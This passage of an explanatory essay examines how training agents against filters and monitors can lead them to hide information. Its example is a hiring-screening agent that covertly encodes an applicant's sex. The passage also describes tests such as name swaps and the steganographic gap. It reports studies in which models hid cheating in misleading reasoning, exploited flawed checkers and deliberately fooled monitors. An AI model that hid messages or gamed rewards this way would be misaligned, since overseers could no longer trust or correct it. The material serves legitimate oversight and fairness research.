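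Anthropic saw a risk that this could teach concealment. It explains that a reward for finishing a task could encourage more covert versions of the behaviour, so the new environments reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour. In the screening case, this would mean training the sender with the filter's penalty but without the prediction reward. Using a code would then bring no reward, and silence would score as well as any other policy that the filter accepts.

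The separation is only partial if other parts of the same training run reward finished tasks. A model learns from the whole run, so it could combine what it learns about what not to display with what it learns about getting results. That would depend on how far it carries habits from one kind of task to another. Anthropic reports that it built the new environments to differ from its evaluations and from the settings where staff first saw the behaviour, so the improvement it wants also depends on habits carrying over.

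An overseer's findings can also reach training through people. Anthropic does not train directly on its monitors' verdicts, but its staff read them and sometimes change the training in response. If they repeatedly adjusted the data until a monitor stopped flagging problems, they would be selecting for models that avoid its flags, much as RL would, though far more slowly. Anthropic tries to limit this by first looking for the cause of each problem a monitor flags. Staff then build a separate, simple test that reproduces the problem, measure their fixes against that test, and base the training data for the fix on a third source. This keeps the original monitor as a check that nobody has optimised against directly.

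### Penalties that outlast the training that applied them

Training on outputs can change the CoT even when no grader sees it. Redwood's critique suggests that Anthropic's models do not distinguish sharply between the CoT and the output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output. If so, a penalty on outputs will affect how the models reason. Greenblatt guesses there, without measurements, that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that training on outputs contributes more to this than the accidental grading of the CoT does.

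Models can also inherit habits from older models. Early in training, Anthropic trains each model on transcripts from its predecessors, which were trained on transcripts from theirs. The chain goes back to models that, in Anthropic's words, "did have some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning. A new model could therefore be less open in its reasoning about certain subjects even if its own RL never penalized openness. OpenAI also fine-tunes some models on the outputs of earlier ones. In its review, Redwood says that this practice and the influence of output training are both plausibly more important for monitorability than the small share of CoTs that OpenAI graded by mistake.

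A commenter on that review suggests that imitation could have this effect even if the older model reasoned openly. Learning from existing examples may teach a model that its reasoning should look presentable, so it might avoid writing things that RL alone would have led it to write. The commenter is unsure how much this matters in practice.

A company that audits a screening agent can compare training runs with and without its filter, but removing the filter removes only the penalty that the company applied. If the base model already avoids mentioning a candidate's sex because of what its predecessors learned, the agent may not mention it in either run. The company could then wrongly conclude that its filter has no effect. It would first need to check that the model mentions sex openly when doing so is useful and nobody penalises it.

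### Which of the two agents learns

The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic concern single models. In the screening case, two agents have to share a code, and how it could arise depends on which of them the training updates.

Of the earlier experiments that updated both sides while another model judged the messages, CycleGAN's produced a hidden signal and Greenblatt's did not.

A company might instead train only the sender and use an existing model as the receiver. Because the receiver doesn't change, the sender cannot establish an arbitrary code. It can still learn which wording changes the receiver's prediction, much as the wording of one sentence affected the judges' scores in Nghiem and colleagues' study. A sender rewarded for matching biased decisions could learn to write less assertive sentences about women, and the receiver would predict fewer hires for them without having learned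 anything about sex.

Such a summary carries information about sex beyond the permitted facts, and the receiver's prediction depends on that information. But another copy of the same off-the-shelf model would react the same way, so the steganographic gap between the receiver and a similar Sentinel would be close to zero. An overseer who relied on that gap would miss the problem, though one who compared the wording of men's and women's summaries could find it.

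If the company trains only the receiver, the sender does not change, so the filter cannot select for a code. The receiver can still learn to use any differences already in the summaries.

Finally, the company might use one model for both roles and train the same weights in both. The agents would then have the advantages of a single model that reads its own CoT. If a filter also penalised the summaries, this arrangement would be the most likely to produce a code.

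## Testing for hidden information and removing the reason for it

A company that suspects its screening agents of passing on candidates' sex can change the sex stated in an application and see whether the receiving agent responds differently. Published name-swap audits mostly covered models that nobody had trained on hiring records. The company can repeat the test on its own agents at several stages of training to find out how much the reward added to any difference.

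### Changing only the attribute

The tester makes two versions of each application, identical except that one has a man's name and pronouns and the other a woman's. The sender writes a new summary of each version, and the receiver makes its prediction from the summary alone. If the predictions differ systematically, information about the applicant's sex is reaching the receiver. Summaries also vary by chance, so the tester repeats some runs unchanged, as Nghiem and colleagues did.

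The counts below are invented. They show 1,000 applications, in two versions each, passing through four pairs of agents.

| Agents | Predicted hires, men's versions | Predicted hires, women's versions | Summaries that mention sex (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the records | 480 | 490 | 310 |
| Trained without a penalty | 500 | 40 | 1,960 |
| Trained with a penalty | 450 | 330 | 8 |
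| Trained with a penalty, records without label bias | 485 | 480 | 6 |

The agents trained with a penalty predict 120 more hires for men than for women. The agents slightly favoured women before training, so an existing bias towards men does not explain the gap. The gap almost disappears when the records contain no label bias, so the biased reward is the likely cause. Without the penalty, the gap is 460 and the sender states nearly everyone's sex. The penalty therefore removed almost all open mentions of sex but left about a quarter of the gap. A company that checked only how often its filter fired would miss the remaining gap.

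Chance could still account for some of this. Suppose 200 predictions change from hire to reject when the man's version is replaced with the woman's, and 80 change from reject to hire. If repeat runs on the same version also change about 80 predictions in each direction, the 80 changes to hire are probably noise. The net loss of 120 hires is unlikely to be noise, because its standard error is only about 17. Each row would also need several training runs, since only one of Skaf and colleagues' three final coin-tracking runs found a good code.

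The gap alone does not prove there is a hidden code, because the sender may leave out women's achievements. The tester can check this by keeping only the pairs of summaries that state the same facts. If women still get fewer predicted hires in those pairs, the wording is responsible. This check would miss the hobby code.

Proxies can mislead the test in either direction. If the sender relies on netball clubs and women's colleges instead of names, changing the name leaves those details in place, so the summary stays much the same. The agents might then predict hiring for 45% of real male applicants and 33% of real female applicants, while the name swap changes the balance by only 10 predictions in 1,000. The 12-percentage-point gap could come from proxies or from real differences in qualifications, and the name swap does not distinguish between these explanations.

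If the tester also replaces the clubs and colleges, the gap might rise to 110 in 1,000. But a college is a qualification too, so part of the rise may be a response to legitimate information. Changing only the name creates odd applications, such as a man's name beside a women's college, and the sender may react to the mismatch. Because each test has a drawback, it is reasonable to run both and report both gaps.

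### Comparing the receiver with an outsider

A swap test can show that sex reaches the receiver, but not whether an overseer could have read it in the summary. For that, the tester can use Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap, which is the receiver's gain from a message minus the gain of an equally capable Sentinel that does not know the code. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version:

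Δ̃ = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

A value of 1 means the Sentinel gains nothing from the message, and 0 means both agents gain equally. The measure is meaningful only if the receiver gains something.

The tester must be able to show both agents the same message, know the correct answers, and see the message's effects during the test. Prompting may fail to bring out an agent's best performance. If prompting understates the Sentinel's ability, the test raises a false alarm, and if it understates the receiver's, the test can miss a code. A receiver that recognised the test could also underperform on purpose.

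Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on planted codes by training three models to track a coin, one with no code, one with two codewords and one with four. When the four-codeword model was the receiver, the uncoded model, acting as the Sentinel, missed 92% of the value of the receiver's reasoning. A Sentinel that knew two of the four codewords missed 29%. When two identical models filled both roles, the gap was about zero. The gap shrank when the Sentinel had more time to reason about the text, so a large gap may partly reflect a Sentinel that stopped too soon.

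Another of their experiments has much the same design as the screening case, in which a model summarises a loan application and then decides from the summary alone. The recorded decisions depend entirely on whether the applicant is English or Welsh, while the applicant's finances predict them only about 70% of the time. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B by RL with a penalty for naming the nationality. The model wrote about one nationality in a positive tone and the other in a negative tone, and reached about 90% accuracy.

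The untrained base model used the tone just as well, and both models predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time with the summary. The normalised gap was −1.00 because the summary raised the base model's accuracy by 22 percentage points and the trained model's by 11. Since both reached 88%, the base model must have started lower, at about 66% against 77%. The negative gap therefore reflects unequal starting points more than any difference in how well the models used the summary.

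When the researchers asked for the applicant's nationality instead, both models were right less than half the time. Anwar and colleagues take this to mean that neither could extract it. But nationality fully determines the recorded decision, so anyone who knew the rule could turn the 88% accurate decisions into equally accurate guesses of nationality. An overseer that only asks a model to guess a candidate's group from a summary could therefore wrongly conclude that the summary doesn't reveal it.

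Anwar and colleagues say their training targeted the difference in tone, so this run is weak evidence that a biased reward alone would produce it. They report more relevant evidence from Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who devised the task and whose model discovered its encodings through the reward. That model first used tone, then switched after much more training to a private code that produced a positive gap against a base model. If this is typical, an audit early in training could find only a public signal and miss the private code that later replaces it.

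Anwar and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, which Anthropic uses to look for encoded reasoning. They trained models to mark nationality in loan summaries with six codes, two based on formatting, two on wording or grammar, and two on meaning. Before paraphrasing, the receiver was always right. A mild paraphraser left its accuracy at 84% or more for five of the six codes. An aggressive paraphraser largely removed the four codes based on formatting and wording or grammar, but accuracy stayed at 95% and 100% for the two based on meaning. The aggressive paraphraser also damaged relevant content in 16% of the summaries, for instance by turning annual expenses into monthly ones.

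The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 percentage points. The largest gap was overstated because the Sentinel had trouble with an unfamiliar style of summary. When it first rewrote those summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would cut the gap to about 35 points. Since the researchers planted all six codes, these results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail on codes that arise through RL.

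Anwar and colleagues prove that the measure can miss hidden information. A message can have a zero gap until the receiver learns something else. In screening, for example, a phrase might mark women in applications for nursing jobs and men in applications for engineering jobs. A test that withheld the job title would find nothing, but in use the receiver would see the title and could decode the phrase. Anwar and colleagues also prove that for any finite list of test questions, some message can show no gap on any of them and still hide the answer to a question that isn't on the list. A company worried that messages encode applicants' sex therefore has to test for sex specifically, and give the receiver everything it will see in use.

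### Why passing one overseer is weak evidence

Researchers found the same problem in text classifiers before large language models were common. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to turn tweets into lists of numbers, called representations. One classifier used these numbers to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author from the same numbers. Training rewarded the network for making the first classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

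This worked as measured by the adversary's accuracy, which fell to 49.0% in the test with sentiment and race, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data. It predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets the network had not seen in training. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy in all four tests.

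| Task and attribute | Attribute recovered, no adversary in training | Attribute recovered, adversary in training | Task accuracy, before and after adding the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy at predicting gender was close to chance, yet most of the recoverable information about gender remained in the representation. A likely reason is that the network only had to lower the accuracy of the adversary it was training against, and both kept changing during training. A new classifier can be trained for as long as needed on a representation that no longer changes.

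More information survived when the labels correlated with the attribute, as they do in biased hiring records. Elazar and Goldberg rearranged the sentiment data so that people of one race wrote 80% of the tweets in one class and 20% in the other. A new classifier then recovered race 60.6% of the time despite the adversary. Using five adversaries at once lowered that rate to 58.6%, but task accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.5%.

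These leaks are modest. In the worked example with right-or-wrong scoring, a symmetric code that matched sex 60% of the time would provide no benefit. The network may also have just failed to remove the information, rather than developed a code for it. The result is still a good reason to distrust an overseer's score when training used that same overseer.

Later work offers stronger but narrower guarantees. *LEACE* (2023) repeats Elazar and Goldberg's warning and offers exact removal against linear classifiers, which decide from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. Karvonen and Marks's edit to models' activations is also linear. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that existing methods remain vulnerable to classifiers that combine the numbers in more complex ways. Its own method guards against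 these classifiers and tracks how much useful information is lost during removal. The loss was smaller with representations from more capable models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that protection is complete if the system reconstructs the original representation perfectly and the stored version is statistically independent of the attribute. Real systems will usually only approximate both conditions.

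All of these methods edit representations, but a screening company has to check text. It can follow Elazar and Goldberg's advice by training a new classifier to predict sex from the finished summaries, and another to predict it from a list of the permitted facts in each summary. If the first is clearly more accurate on new candidates, the summaries contain information about sex beyond those facts. With 1,000 test summaries, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a classifier that was right 55% of the time would be unlikely to be guessing. A negative result rules out only the codes that the classifier could have learned from its training examples.

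### What each remedy removes

A hidden code helps the sender only if information about the candidate's sex improves the score, the penalty for stating it openly is too large, and the sender has that information. A company can therefore remove the reason for the code by eliminating any one of these conditions. The table shows the effect of each remedy on the worked example, with right-or-wrong scoring and a penalty of 0.3. The code matches the sender's belief about the candidate's sex 90% of the time, and the filter never detects the code.

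| Remedy | Silence | Open mention | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Raise qualified women's hiring rate in the records from 40% to 55% | 0.7625 | 0.6875 | 0.7625 |
| Drop the penalty from training | 0.725 | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| Hide sex from the sender, which can still guess it 75% of the time | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.725 |

Correcting the labels addresses the cause of the problem. In this example, even a partial correction removes the code's advantage, though under logarithmic scoring the same correction would only reduce it. The company has to know how large the bias is, which its own records may not show. If it overcorrects, sex again helps predict the labels, but in the opposite direction. The company could instead reward predictions of job performance, but it has performance data only for people it hired, and managers' ratings may be biased too.

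Changing the scoring rule takes less work. But right-or-wrong scoring removed the incentive in the large US employers' records only because it made "no contact" the best prediction for every candidate, and a tool that predicts the same thing for everyone can't help choose whom to interview. Balancing the records or ranking the candidates would make the tool useful, but would also bring the incentive back.

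If the overseer's verdict doesn't affect the reward, the agents' best policy is to mention a candidate's sex openly. Anthropic and OpenAI already try to keep such verdicts out of the reward for the CoT, though not for finished text. With open mention, the company can see that its agents rely on sex, but they rely on it more than they do with the code. In the worked example, the gap between men's and women's predicted hiring rates is 40 percentage points with the code and 50 with open mention. The company also can't simply delete the mentions once the agents are in use, because a receiver that has always been given a candidate's sex may behave unpredictably without it. Retraining the sender and receiver on the edited summaries would put the filter back in the training loop.

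This remedy does not guarantee honest text either. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained models in three environments with flawed rewards. In one, a mathematics checker accepted any negative number as correct. Even when no monitor affected the reward, models in two of the environments learned to write a CoT that looked like real work and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward slowed the growth of cheating but made the CoTs more misleading in all three. A company that leaves the verdict out can therefore expect more cheating early on, and text that is easier to monitor but still not fully reliable.

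Withholding sex from the sender limits how accurate any code can be. A sender that guesses sex correctly 75% of the time falls short of the 80% that a symmetric code needs in the worked example. A network that Elazar and Goldberg trained to predict gender from single tweets was right 67.7% of the time, and a CV contains far more text. Some applications will reveal sex with near certainty, such as by naming a women's college, and one-sided cues like this can make a code worthwhile even when the average guess is poor. Under logarithmic scoring, a guess that is right 75% of the time is still worth 0.031 bits, about a quarter of the full value.

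Removing more proxies lowers that figure but also removes legitimate information. A women's college is evidence of education, and a parental leave entry explains a gap in employment. As in the music course example, a model that isn't given candidates' sex may also misjudge women whose scores come from a biased test. The company should keep the removed details in a separate file, because it cannot run any of the tests above without knowing each candidate's sex.

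### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues propose leaving the flawed reward and the monitor in place and adding a third reward for a CoT that is informative about the answer. Let x be the problem, z the CoT and o the answer. For each attempt, they estimate

Î = log π(o | z, x) − log [ (1/K) Σₖ π(o | zₖ, x) ]

where π is the probability that the model gives to its answer, and the zₖ are K = 16 CoTs that it wrote for the same problem. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT but only 0.2 on average after all 16, the estimate is log 4, or about 1.4. If the model works towards one half and then answers −50 to exploit the checker, the estimate is close to zero when the other CoTs make −50 just as likely. The researchers cap this reward so that it does not overwhelm the others.

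The theory behind the new reward only partly supports it. The paper proves that reading the CoT can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I(Y; Z | X)), where Y is the property that the monitor looks for, such as cheating. With 0.005 nats of information, the rise is at most ten percentage points. But the new reward uses the information that the CoT carries about Y and everything else in the answer, so training could increase the reward without making cheating any easier to detect.

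The extra reward mostly helped in the experiments. With it, a model that wrote short programs stopped cheating during training, and the mathematics model never started. In the third environment, where the model translated mathematical statements into a formal language, cheating fell but did not stop. The monitor stayed accurate in the first two environments, but less clearly so in the third.

The same objective partly repaired models whose CoT had already become uninformative. The researchers took the programming model that had cheated most under monitor pressure and trained it further with this objective, without the task reward or the monitor's verdict. The monitor's accuracy returned to about 79%, its level before RL. In gpt-oss-120B, earlier training for brevity had cut the average CoT from 1,221 tokens to 316, and a judge's rating of how much of the necessary reasoning it contained had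 fallen from 0.89 to 0.74. Further training with the objective raised the rating to 0.86, but it also raised the average length to 886 tokens, reversing most of the earlier reduction.

The main weakness is that the model's own probabilities determine the reward. If the model understands a code that the monitor cannot read, the code counts as informative. The researchers saw signs of this when they rewarded a small model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that its answer would be wrong. Of five runs with the extra reward, one gave up fooling the monitor, and three fooled it part of the time, partly by writing mistakes into the CoT and then ignoring them. The last wrote heavily encoded text and got the highest information estimate, but it did badly on the equations. The experiment shows that the objective would not discourage a code, but not that one would arise incidentally,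 because deception was rewarded directly.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues suggest using an outside model's probabilities instead, but leave this to future work. That would not be enough in the screening case, because the estimate compares texts written for the same input, here 16 summaries of one candidate's application. A sender that consistently marked women would mark all 16 in the same way, so the code would cancel out of the comparison and the reward would neither favour nor discourage it. The objective would have to compare summaries of different candidates to affect such a code.
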